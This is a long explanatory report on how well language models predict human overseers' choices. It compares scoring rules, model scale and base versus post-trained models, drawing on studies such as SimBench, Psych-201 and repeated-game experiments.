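| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | Approve (correct) | Approve (correct) | Neither |
| SimBench score | 45.5 | 45.5 | Neither |
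| Correlation across the three options | 0.988 | 0.984 | A, barely |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.97 | 0.89 | B |

Replacing model B with model A would count as no change, a tiny improvement or a decline, depending on the measure. The true chance of anything other than approval is 30%, but model A puts it at 10% and model B at 50%. If the software consults a person whenever its model puts that chance above 20%, model A would let this request through and model B would stop it. Log-likelihood favors model B here, which is a good reason to use it when the scheme acts on probabilities. If the scheme acts only on the most likely answer, the two models are interchangeable on this request.

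### When the score reverses the trend

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a larger reversal of this kind among real models. They asked language models to forecast quantities in simulations of the strategy game Freeciv, such as the size of a civilization's treasury many turns later. Each forecast consisted of five percentiles. The 90th, for instance, is a value that the model gives the outcome a 10% chance of exceeding. They ranked the models by capability using an index that combines many benchmarks, so "more capable" here mixes differences in size, generation, post-training and reasoning.

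Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts with two rules. The Brier score takes one yes-or-no question, such as whether the treasury will exceed a certain amount, and charges (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up that penalty over every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

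where y is now the actual outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For the four kinds of quantity that often fell during a game, the rank correlation between capability and forecasting performance across 28 models was +0.50 by the Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS.

Suppose a treasury grows quickly until a war stops the growth, leaving it at 300 coins. A strong model had given a 90% chance that it would exceed 250 and put its 90th percentile at 10,000. A weaker model had given an 80% chance and put its 90th percentile at 1,000. For the 250-coin question, the strong model's Brier penalty is 0.01 and the weaker model's is 0.04. But when the outcome falls below the 90th percentile, that percentile's contribution to a CRPS-type score is proportional to a tenth of the distance between them, which is 970 for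 the strong model and 70 for the weaker one.

In the Freeciv games, more capable models likewise raised their upper percentiles to follow the growth, while their lower percentiles did not move. The same pattern appeared in 1,339 records of pre-vaccine measles outbreaks in American states, where more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold the researchers tried. In simulated data, CRPS got worse with capability when exponential growth ended in a fall, but improved when the growth before the fall was linear. Merrill and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 models at two sizes, before and after post-training, and found that larger size and post-training each worsened the errors after a crash.

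This result shows that a trend across models can depend on the scoring rule, even when both rules are reasonable. It doesn't show that stronger models predict overseers worse, because these are forecasts of quantities, and an overseer choosing among three options can't produce an outcome thousands of times smaller than the forecast. For overseers, the most likely version of the problem is a successor that becomes more confident and more accurate about ordinary approvals but gives almost no probability to the rare refusal. Its accuracy would rise while its log-likelihood got worse. A tester should report both measures and choose the main one before seeing the results.

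### How much human data the model is worth

None of these scores has an obvious practical unit. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose one, the equivalent sample size. It is the number of real observations that an ordinary statistical algorithm needs before it predicts as well as the language model. If e(N) is the algorithm's expected error after training on N observations, and e(LLM) is the language model's error, then

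N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM).

To estimate it, Gao and colleagues used an American household survey. They gave GPT-4 a description of each respondent, including age, job, education and family, and asked it to predict a fact about that person. Then they trained two algorithms on samples of increasing size from the same survey and looked for the sample size at which each predicted as well as GPT-4. The survey data came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorized the answers.

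| What GPT-4 predicted | Its error | Equivalent sample size, lower bounds for the two algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person owns a home | 24% wrong | 590 and 676 |
| Whether the person drinks | 40% wrong | 41 and 59 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean square) | 17 and 20 |
| Whether the person smokes | 23% wrong | 1 and 1 |

GPT-4 was slightly more accurate about smoking than about home ownership. Yet an algorithm would need data from at least 590 people to match its predictions about home ownership, and almost no data to match its predictions about smoking. This is probably because most people don't smoke, so the algorithm can do about as well by giving everyone the same answer. Likewise, a model that matches 97% of a developer's clicks may do little better than one that always predicts the most common click.

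The measure also helps someone running an oversight scheme decide whether to use a language model at all. If the model predicts the developer only as well as an algorithm trained on 200 of her decisions, and her software has already logged 5,000, a small algorithm trained on the log will probably predict her better. The equivalent sample size depends on the algorithm, the prompt and the task, so a comparison between an old model and its successor should use the same algorithm for both, preferably a strong one. Gao and colleagues' main experiment used a single model, so it doesn't show whether the equivalent sample size grows with capability.

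### Why the target is below 100%

Overseers disagree with each other, so even an excellent predictor will miss some of their judgments. A practical benchmark is the human agreement rate, or how often one qualified person's judgment matches another's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated human agreement rate of 77%. Guessing would get 50%, so the model gained 10 of the 27 points between chance and the human rate. With only 92 pairs, the standard error of its score is about 5 points, so a difference of a few points between two models could easily be due to chance.

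An agreement rate also depends on how the tester collects the judgments. Baig and colleagues let researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only labels the researchers held with strong confidence. Both steps raise agreement, so it would be unfair to compare a model's accuracy on hasty, unfiltered judgments with that 77%. Testers should give people and models the same items and the same information.

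A model can also beat the rate at which overseers agree with each other without understanding any individual overseer. If overseers approve 70% of the time, refuse 20% and escalate 10%, two of them chosen at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%. A model that always predicts "approve" is right 70% of the time, because it always gives the most common answer, while some overseers give other answers. When the target is one developer, a better benchmark is how often she gives the same answer to the same request a week later, once she has forgotten her first answer.

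## Comparing models of different size and generation

Larger language models usually predict people's choices better than smaller ones, and where they don't, they mostly do about as well. Sometimes larger models do worse, which is called inverse scaling. This is clearest when researchers use a model's word probabilities to predict how long people take to read each word. The best-controlled results come from base models.

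### Base models that differ only in scale

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) compares 85 base models with 0.2 billion to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models share a design and a source of web text, and each was trained with a total of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). The same total can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, so the researchers used the best combination for each total.

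The models made three kinds of prediction. For opinions, they predicted how a narrowly defined group, such as religious working-class women in rural Bangladesh, answered questions from the World Values Survey. For behavior, they used one participant's earlier choices and rewards in a psychology experiment, taken from a collection called Psych-101, to predict that person's next choice. For life-course forecasts, they used a person's answers to an American survey that began in 1986 to predict the same person's answer in 2019. The behavioral task is the closest of the three to predicting the developer's next click from a log of her earlier ones.

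Each model's score was a loss, which is lower for better predictions. In all three settings, the loss L fell as compute C rose, roughly along the line

log L ≈ α + β log C,

with β below zero. If β were −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%. Compute accounted for 97% of the variation in loss for behavior (r² = 0.97), 88% for life-course forecasts and 85% for opinions. These percentages measure how closely the models follow the line. They don't measure how steep it is, and a very regular improvement can still be slow.

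The controlled models were too small to show how accurate a much larger model would be. Ziems and colleagues therefore also tested 35 open base models from several developers, the largest being Llama 2 70B, and fitted curves that convert loss into accuracy. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between options with unknown payouts and had to decide when to try something new. The best model predicted 72% of their choices. Reaching 90% would take about 40 times as much compute, if both the trend and the conversion hold.

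Life-course forecasts look much less promising. The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time. Gaining another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more compute, and the projected ceiling was only 77%.

All of these projections extrapolate the trend a long way. Yi 1.5 34B has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 7,000 times the largest controlled budget. Ziems and colleagues treat the projections as rough magnitudes. A projection of 90% accuracy can also be right only if people are consistent enough for anyone to predict 90% of their choices.

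For opinions, the loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log penalty of a prediction minus the lowest penalty possible. In the earlier example of 100 overseers, model A's penalty was 0.97 and the minimum was 0.80, so its divergence was 0.17. The lowest average divergence among the larger models was 0.23 for groups in India and 0.48 for groups in Myanmar. In the controlled models, the divergence for Myanmar fell by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute, so Ziems and colleagues estimate that it would approach zero with about 83 times as much compute (10^(0.48/0.25)). That is probably optimistic, because a divergence can't be negative and the line must therefore flatten before it reaches zero. The calculation also takes its slope from the small models and its starting point from larger models that learned from other text.

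General ability predicted fidelity much better for some populations than for others. Ziems and colleagues combined the larger models' results on standard benchmarks into one score, which explained 60% of the variation in how well the models predicted Canadians but 6% for Pakistanis. The link was stronger for places that the training text mentions more often. In a sample of a billion tokens, the names of ten Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, while those of ten cities in Myanmar appeared 761 times. Upgrading a model may therefore improve its predictions less for overseers from groups that rarely appear in such text than for software developers, whose code reviews and complaints are common on the web.

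### Where scale does not reliably help

On at least a third of the Psych-101 tasks, Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to improve predictions. They count one task where compute had no effect on the loss and seven where the loss had little relation to accuracy among the larger models.

A model can lower its loss without predicting any more choices correctly. Suppose the developer approves 95 of 100 requests. A small model gives approval an 80% chance every time, and a larger one gives it 95%. The average log loss falls from 0.29 to 0.20, but both models predict approval every time and get 95 right.

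The table gives r² for some of the strongest and weakest tasks. The middle column measures how closely loss followed compute in the controlled models, and the last column measures how closely accuracy followed loss in the larger models.

| What people did | Loss and compute | Accuracy and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between familiar and unfamiliar options | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Chose products using reviews of varying reliability | 0.57 | 0.86 |
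| Chose between gambles, first dataset | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Chose between gambles, second dataset | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Learned several tasks in turn without forgetting | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Chose between options with related rewards | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The two gamble datasets are the most relevant to the developer, because approving a deletion is a gamble. Both concern risk aversion and related biases. In the first, loss fell with compute, and lower loss predicted higher accuracy to some extent. In the second, the fall in loss with compute was not statistically significant, and loss barely predicted accuracy. The evidence on risky choice is therefore mixed, although the paper's abstract lists risk aversion among the human biases that models don't capture better as they scale.

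One possible cause, which Ziems and colleagues raise, is that a person's attitude to risk can change between sessions. If the developer is cautious on Monday and careless on Friday for reasons that don't appear in the log, a larger model can't learn the difference from the log.

Weak scaling might also come from the test. A small model may be unable to pick up a participant's habits from a prompt, or the prompt's format may mislead it. To check, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models on Psych-101, training them further on records of the experiments. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion, and tested them on participants who were not in the training data.

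They then looked at the five tasks with the weakest scaling. After fine-tuning, the largest model still had no significant advantage over the smallest on four of them, including the second dataset of gambles. Size did help on the fifth, which examined whether people's impatience explains how they explore new options. It also helped on two comparison tasks that had scaled well from the start. Those two tasks used the same small amount of training data, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the four flat results. The test can't rule out gains above 8 billion parameters, and on one of the four tasks the scores varied erratically with size.

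Among the larger models, loss fell significantly with general ability on 15 of the 22 tasks that Ziems and colleagues list, and it did not rise significantly on any. The 15 include the task with related rewards, where compute had made no difference to the small models. The larger models also differ in design and training text, so size may not be the reason for the improvement. But these experiments do not support the worry that bigger base models will get worse at predicting choices. Binz and colleagues likewise found that newer base models improve on Psych-201, a related collection of experiments.

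Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, so the developer can't tell from their results what to expect from an assistant or a reasoning model, the kinds she would normally use.

### Larger and newer post-trained models

Hu and colleagues tested both base and post-trained models on SimBench, the benchmark of group predictions. They compared sizes within four model families and found that larger models generally scored higher, with or without post-training. They describe the trend as log-linear, meaning each doubling in size adds about the same number of points.

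The scores of the post-trained Qwen2.5 models suggest that the gains from size shrink as models grow. The model with 3 billion parameters scored −12.0, the one with 32 billion scored 23.8, and the one with 72 billion scored 27.6. The gain per doubling of parameters was about 10 points between the first two models and about 3 between the last two. Ziems and colleagues also read SimBench as showing diminishing returns among larger models. Part of the early gain may come from getting better at writing out percentages, which post-trained models have to do, rather than from getting better at predicting people. The smallest model scored worse than a uniform guess would, so it may have been bad at writing out percentages.

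SimBench scores also rise with general ability. Their correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, was 0.939. The models differ in size, generation and post-training, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these differences matters. Each SimBench score is also an average over 20 datasets, which can hide a task that doesn't improve. In the Ziems study, the correlation between general ability and fidelity ranged from 0 to 0.85 across tasks. All of the SimBench models date from 2025 or earlier, so at the end of 2026 they are some generations behind the models a developer would choose between.

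Results from games are similar. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, asked twelve language models to predict how often people chose each option in more than 2,400 two-player games with two options per player. Larger models generally came closer to the human frequencies, but none matched a traditional formula from behavioral economics, which assumes that players think only a few steps ahead and sometimes pick the worse option.

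The largest jump between generations is between two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked both models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between the forecasts and the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts. These results come from one experiment, and the two models differ in much more than size.

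GPT-4 did nearly as well across many experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used it to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with 476 real effects, which equaled or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results can't be the whole explanation. But the predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

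An effect in these experiments is the difference between two groups' average answers, which is easier to predict than the answers themselves. Suppose a red warning on the permission prompt lowers the share of deletions that developers approve from 97% to 90%. A model that predicts a fall from 80% to 50% correctly predicts that the warning makes them more careful. If it makes similar errors for other warnings, it may also rank them correctly by effect size. But it overstates this effect more than fourfold and gets both approval rates badly wrong. A company could use such a model to help design a better prompt, but not to decide in the developers' place which deletions to approve.

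Evidence on models from 2026 is less encouraging, though it doesn't measure a trend in fidelity. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between standard and premium products. When people think of a purchase as a treat, they tend to care more about quality and less about price. Like people, the models chose the premium product more often in that situation. But in the ten models that could be analyzed more closely, only 26% of the combinations of model and situation showed both the greater concern for quality and the lesser concern for price, and larger models were not reliably more human-like. The researchers asked the models to choose for themselves, not to predict what a shopper would do. The result is a reason not to use a model's own choice as a forecast of a person's, whatever the model's size.

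Even if newer models predict people better than older ones, their predictions may still not be good enough. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that surveys of AI "digital twins" estimated American public opinion poorly, and that errors were especially frequent for Republicans and Black adults.

### Reading times and brain scans

People spend longer reading words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a language model by its surprisal, the log penalty −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word.

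Researchers test whether a model's surprisal resembles a reader's by first predicting reading times from simple facts such as each word's length and frequency. They then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the fit improves.

For years, language models that predicted text better also fit human reading times better. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) describes how this reversed with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Surprisal from larger transformers fits reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. More training data has the same effect. In one set of English experiments, the fit improved until a model had been trained on about two billion tokens and then declined, although the model kept getting better at predicting text.

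Brain scans show the same pattern. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used surprisal from 17 base models in three families to predict activity in the brain's language areas. One dataset came from 78 people listening to stories, and the other from two small groups reading short passages. In both, the fit got significantly worse as models got larger. In a simpler analysis that averaged over participants, the decline held up for the stories but was no longer statistically significant for the passages, perhaps because averaging left so little data.

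One explanation is that large models predict rare words too well. Take the sentence "For his gout, the doctor prescribed allopurinol." A small model might give the last word a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of 9.2. A large model trained on many medical texts might give it 1 in 4, which is a surprisal of 1.4. Most readers would slow down at the word, but the large model's low surprisal doesn't predict that. The fit to reading times gets worse because the drop in surprisal is concentrated in rare words, especially nouns and adjectives. If surprisal fell in the same proportion for every word, the fit would stay the same, because the statistical analysis estimates separately for each model how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds.

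Michaelov and Levy propose another cause. They argue that reading times depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous word. Readers typically look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs 110 to 150 milliseconds of that time to prepare the next eye movement. That leaves too little time to work out fully how the words so far fit together. A large model uses the whole passage to predict each word, which is more context than a reader can process before their eyes move on.

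To test this, they used recordings of 470 people reading 55 passages. The frequencies of single words and word pairs correlated most strongly with reading time, and statistics for longer sequences correlated less strongly. They also followed language models through training. The models' surprisal generally matched reading times best when it most resembled these simple statistics, and matched them less well as the models learned more complex patterns.

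The decline isn't universal. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained models of five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese text and compared them on three sets of eye-tracking data. The table shows how much surprisal improved the fit, measured in log-likelihood, to the total time people spent on each word. The rows are based on different amounts of data, so values can only be compared within a row.

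| What people read | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model was the best predictor for the novel but by far the worst for the encyclopedia-style passages. Simple word statistics can't fully explain the difference. During training, the largest model moved away from these statistics by the same amount on the novel and the news reports, but its fit to total reading time then fell 3% below its peak on the novel and 24% below its peak on the news. People may read fiction differently, but with only one novel in the study, Zhu and colleagues can't separate the effect of genre from that of the dataset's other features.

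### From reading a word to approving an action

These experiments show that a model can become better at its own task while becoming a worse stand-in for a person. They are weaker evidence about predicting overseers than they may seem, because the researchers didn't ask the models to predict a reader. Surprisal measures only how improbable a word is according to the model. A large model might assign "allopurinol" low surprisal but, if asked, still correctly predict that people would pause at it because most have never seen the word. Lin and Schuler cite other studies in which larger models predicted brain activity better when researchers used the models' internal states instead of their surprisal. Larger models may therefore contain more information about human readers even when their word probabilities fit those readers less well.

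The Ziems study provides more direct evidence about choices. Its controlled models, like those in the English reading experiments, were base models that differed in scale, and they covered much the same range of sizes. The larger ones were better at predicting choices in psychology experiments. So whatever makes large models worse at matching eye movements doesn't make them worse at predicting human decisions in general.

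But the speed of the decision may matter. The judges who trained the reward model in 2017 took three to five seconds per comparison, more than ten times as long as a reader spends on a word, which gave them time to consider the meaning of what they saw. A developer clicking through her sixtieth prompt may behave more like the reader. She may recognize the word "delete" and a familiar folder name, and click before she has understood the command. If so, a simple count of how often she approved similar commands might predict her as well as a large model does. She can test this by comparing the two on her own log, since no reading experiment can settle it.

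The explanation based on rare words carries over more easily to predicting overseers, because it is a form of the curse of knowledge. The large model gives "allopurinol" a high probability because it has more medical knowledge than the reader. In the same way, a predictor with information about the archived copy of old_results may predict approval when the developer would refuse. The risk is greatest when software uses the model's own judgment of an action to predict the developer's, which is like using a strong chess engine's top-ranked move to predict a beginner's.

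An overall score could easily hide a decline in accuracy on requests where the model has important information that the developer lacks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are like this. The old model predicts the developer correctly on 15 of those 20 and on 885 of the other 980, for a total of 900. The new model predicts her correctly on only 5 of the 20 but on 915 of the others, for a total of 920. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, while accuracy on the 20 requests falls from 75% to 25%. She would see the decline only if she scored those requests separately.

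## Comparing a model before and after post-training

Post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting one person's next choice from their earlier ones, but it often makes a large model better at predicting how a group will answer a single question. Both findings come from comparing base models with the assistants or reasoning models their developers built from them.

### One participant's next response

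Binz and colleagues made this comparison on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. It is 3.5 times as large as Psych-101, which Ziems and colleagues used. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, everything shown on screen and every response. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one of two keys to indicate whether each was a real word. The model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to the response the person gave. The score is negative log-likelihood, averaged over participants held out for testing.

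The main comparison covered three families of open models: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. In almost every pair, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the values, measures the size of this gap. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images as well as text.

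These effects are small. Suppose a base model's average penalty in one experiment is 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.50. A d of 0.14 would raise the average to 0.67, so the probability the model typically gives to what the person did would drop from about 55% to 51%. The developer wouldn't notice the drop in ten predictions, but software that makes thousands a day would accumulate extra errors.

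The loss appeared in every kind of experiment and was largest in those on language and reasoning. Telling the models more about each participant didn't help. The researchers preceded the transcript with a short interview that gave the person's age, gender, nationality and education, along with clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect on predictions ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02. If a model already has a log of the developer's decisions, also telling it that she is a cautious engineer with ten years' experience would therefore probably do little to improve its predictions.

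### More than overconfidence

Post-trained models tend to put most of their probability on one answer, which by itself would worsen their log penalties. Suppose a base model gives 60% to "approve" and 40% to "refuse", and post-training sharpens this to 92% and 8%. The penalty for each refusal rises from 0.9 to 2.5. But the model still favors "approve", so its accuracy stays the same.

As a check, Binz and colleagues compared accuracy instead of log-likelihood on the experiments with a fixed set of options. If post-training only sharpened predictions, the post-trained models would have been at least as accurate as their base models. They were consistently less accurate, so post-training must also have changed which option the models ranked as most likely. Overconfidence may still explain part of the drop in log-likelihood.

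The main results use plain transcripts, without the special markers that developers put around each turn in post-training conversations. When the researchers added these markers, the models trained to follow instructions did worse, especially in the Qwen3 family, so the plain format did not put these models at a disadvantage.

### Repeated games and first moves

Shapira and colleagues found a larger effect in games where people react to an opponent. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families on 10,050 human decisions in four groups of games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale describes products to a buyer over 20 rounds. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to trade with someone else.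 The fourth group has two games, each played for ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The opponents were always language models, though no participant knew this for certain.

Each model read the game so far and assigned a probability to each of the person's options. The researchers correlated these probabilities with what people did and counted the model with the higher correlation as the winner. They excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid options, or if neither reached a correlation of 0.3.

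| What the models predicted | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
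| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons across the four groups of repeated games, and 380 of 480 without the exclusions. The result didn't depend on the prompt either. When both models in a pair received the same plain text, base models still won five times as often. When the models were explicitly told to predict what a participant had decided, base models won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation.

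Base models' advantage disappears when people have no history to react to. In the three games where the researchers could test this, post-trained models were more often the better predictors in the first round, but base models were far more often better from the second round on. Post-trained models also did better across 2,416 games that people played only once and 1,001 choices between two lotteries. In the games played once, people's choices correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. A model that leans towards the textbook answer predicts people more accurately where they stay close to that answer.

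Part of the reversal could come from a difference in what the models had to predict. In the repeated games they predicted individual decisions, but in the one-shot games and lotteries they predicted what share of people chose each option. The first-round results count against this explanation because they also concern individual decisions. However, only the bargaining result (61 to 32) is decisive, and a margin of 39 to 33 could easily be chance.

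### How training for approval could shift a prediction

Shapira and colleagues trace the pattern to a common method of post-training. The method rewards a model for outputs that people approve of and penalizes it for moving too far from the base model. The best possible result of such training is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the probability the base model gives to response x, r(x) is the reward for that response, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The symbol ∝ means that the values still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

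Suppose a base model predicts that a player will cooperate with probability 60% and retaliate with probability 40%. Cooperating earns a reward of 1, retaliating earns 0, and β is 0.5. The weight on cooperation becomes 0.6 × exp(2) = 4.43, and the weight on retaliation stays at 0.4 × exp(0) = 0.4. Dividing each by their sum, 4.83, gives probabilities of 92% and 8%.

This shift can make predictions better or worse, depending on how often people cooperate. If they cooperate 60% of the time, the average log penalty rises from 0.67 to about 1.05. If they cooperate 95% of the time, it falls from 0.53 to 0.21, because the base model had underestimated how often they cooperate.

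The shift can also change which answer the model ranks as most likely. Suppose the base model assigns 30% to cooperation and 70% to retaliation after a betrayal. The same reward raises cooperation to 76% and lowers retaliation to 24%, so the model now predicts that the player will cooperate. Sharpening alone would have raised the probability of retaliation further. A reward-based shift would therefore explain why post-trained models had lower accuracy on Psych-201, as well as lower log-likelihood.

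In the disk-space example, suppose the base model gives a 90% chance that the developer will click "allow", and the people who judged outputs in training preferred caution about deleting files. With a reward of 1 for refusing and β at 0.5, the predicted chance of a refusal rises from 10% to 45%, which overstates how cautious the actual developer is.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, since Shapira and colleagues didn't measure any model's reward or vary β. Their best argument is that post-trained models predict people better than base models do on lotteries and one-shot games. If post-training had simply damaged what the models had learned about people, they should have done worse on every task.

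### Worse than before, or only further behind?

The gap between base and post-trained models is growing. In Qwen models trained to follow instructions, Binz and colleagues measured an average d of 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The gap is also wider in larger models. Shapira and colleagues found that the median difference in correlation between the two versions in bargaining was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The difference rose from 0.35 to 0.43 in negotiation, and from 0.04 to 0.11 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes.

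The Qwen base models improved over the same period, so the newer post-trained models may still predict people better than the older ones did. The gap between base and post-trained models grew by about 0.14 standard deviations from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5, so the post-trained models got worse only if the base models improved by less than that. Binz and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the post-trained models got worse.

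The scores Shapira and colleagues publish for individual pairs give a partial answer for bargaining. From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3, the 32-billion-parameter base model's correlation with human decisions rose from 0.19 to 0.44, and the post-trained model's rose from −0.23 to −0.14. Both improved, but the gap between them widened. The post-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama model also improved, from −0.36 in Llama 3 to −0.27 in Llama 3.1. But the correlation for the post-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell from 0.08 in the first generation to −0.12 in the second, and was −0.10 in the third.

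The predictions in these few pairs were poor, but they did not get steadily worse from one generation to the next. A negative correlation means the model tended to give acceptance a higher probability in situations where people were more likely to reject the offer.

The correlations themselves do not rise or fall steadily with model size either. Among post-trained Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, the correlation in bargaining was −0.21 at 1 billion parameters, −0.13 at 3 billion, −0.03 at 8 billion and −0.27 at 70 billion. The base versions all scored between 0.39 and 0.45.

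A developer who wants a base model as the predictor may not find a suitable one. The best predictor on Psych-201 was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, partly because the latest Qwen generations have no public base models that large. All 120 pairs in the games study also have public weights. Outsiders can't get the base versions of closed commercial models, so they can measure how well the finished models predict people but not how post-training changed that ability.

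### Why SimBench points the other way

On SimBench, the benchmark of group predictions, Hu and colleagues found that post-training generally raised the scores of models above roughly 10 billion parameters and lowered those of smaller models.

| Model and parameters | Base score | Post-trained score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.1 | −0.2 |
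| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 15.9 | 18.3 |

The benefit depended on how much people disagreed. For a question with k options, normalized entropy is

H = −Σ P ln P / ln k,

where P is the share of people who chose each option. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly split. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank almost in a straight line as disagreement grew (r = −0.94), reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and turned into a loss above that.

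With two options, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76% to 24%. The 100 overseers who split 70%, 20% and 10% over the folder have an entropy of 0.73, close to the point where post-training stops helping. Prompts that users approve 97% of the time have an entropy of 0.19, well inside the range where it helps. So a post-trained predictor could score better on average over routine requests but do worse on contested requests.

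This pattern fits the formula for approval training, which improves predictions when most people do the approved thing and worsens them when people are divided. Hu and colleagues also estimated that post-training lowered the score by 1.7 points by narrowing the model's predictions, and raised it by 6.5 points through its other effects, which probably include a better grasp of instructions.

Hu and colleagues scored the OLMo 2 models at intermediate stages of post-training. One stage trains the model on example answers, and the next trains it on preferences between pairs of answers. Preference training lowered the score from −11.4 to −19.6 at 7 billion parameters, but raised it from −20.5 to 9.4 at 13 billion and from 11.3 to 19.8 at 32 billion. If the reward-based shift were preference training's only effect, this stage should cause most of the drop in score. It must also teach larger models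 something useful for this test.

SimBench still seems to contradict the other two studies, which differ from it in three ways.

| | Psych-201 | Repeated games | SimBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One person's next response, given the session so far | One person's next decision, given the game so far | A group's answers to a single question |
| How the test obtains the prediction | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Token probabilities for base models, stated percentages for post-trained ones |
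| Score | Negative log-likelihood | Correlation | Distance from the true shares, compared with a uniform guess |

The difference in target probably matters a great deal. SimBench questions, like lotteries and first rounds, come with no record of earlier choices, and post-trained models predicted better than base models on all three. When Shapira and colleagues gave models a single choice between gambles and asked what share of people chose each option, post-trained models usually did better. When Binz and colleagues gave models one person's earlier choices between gambles and tested them on the next one, base models did better. Base models learn in pre-training to continue a record in the same manner.

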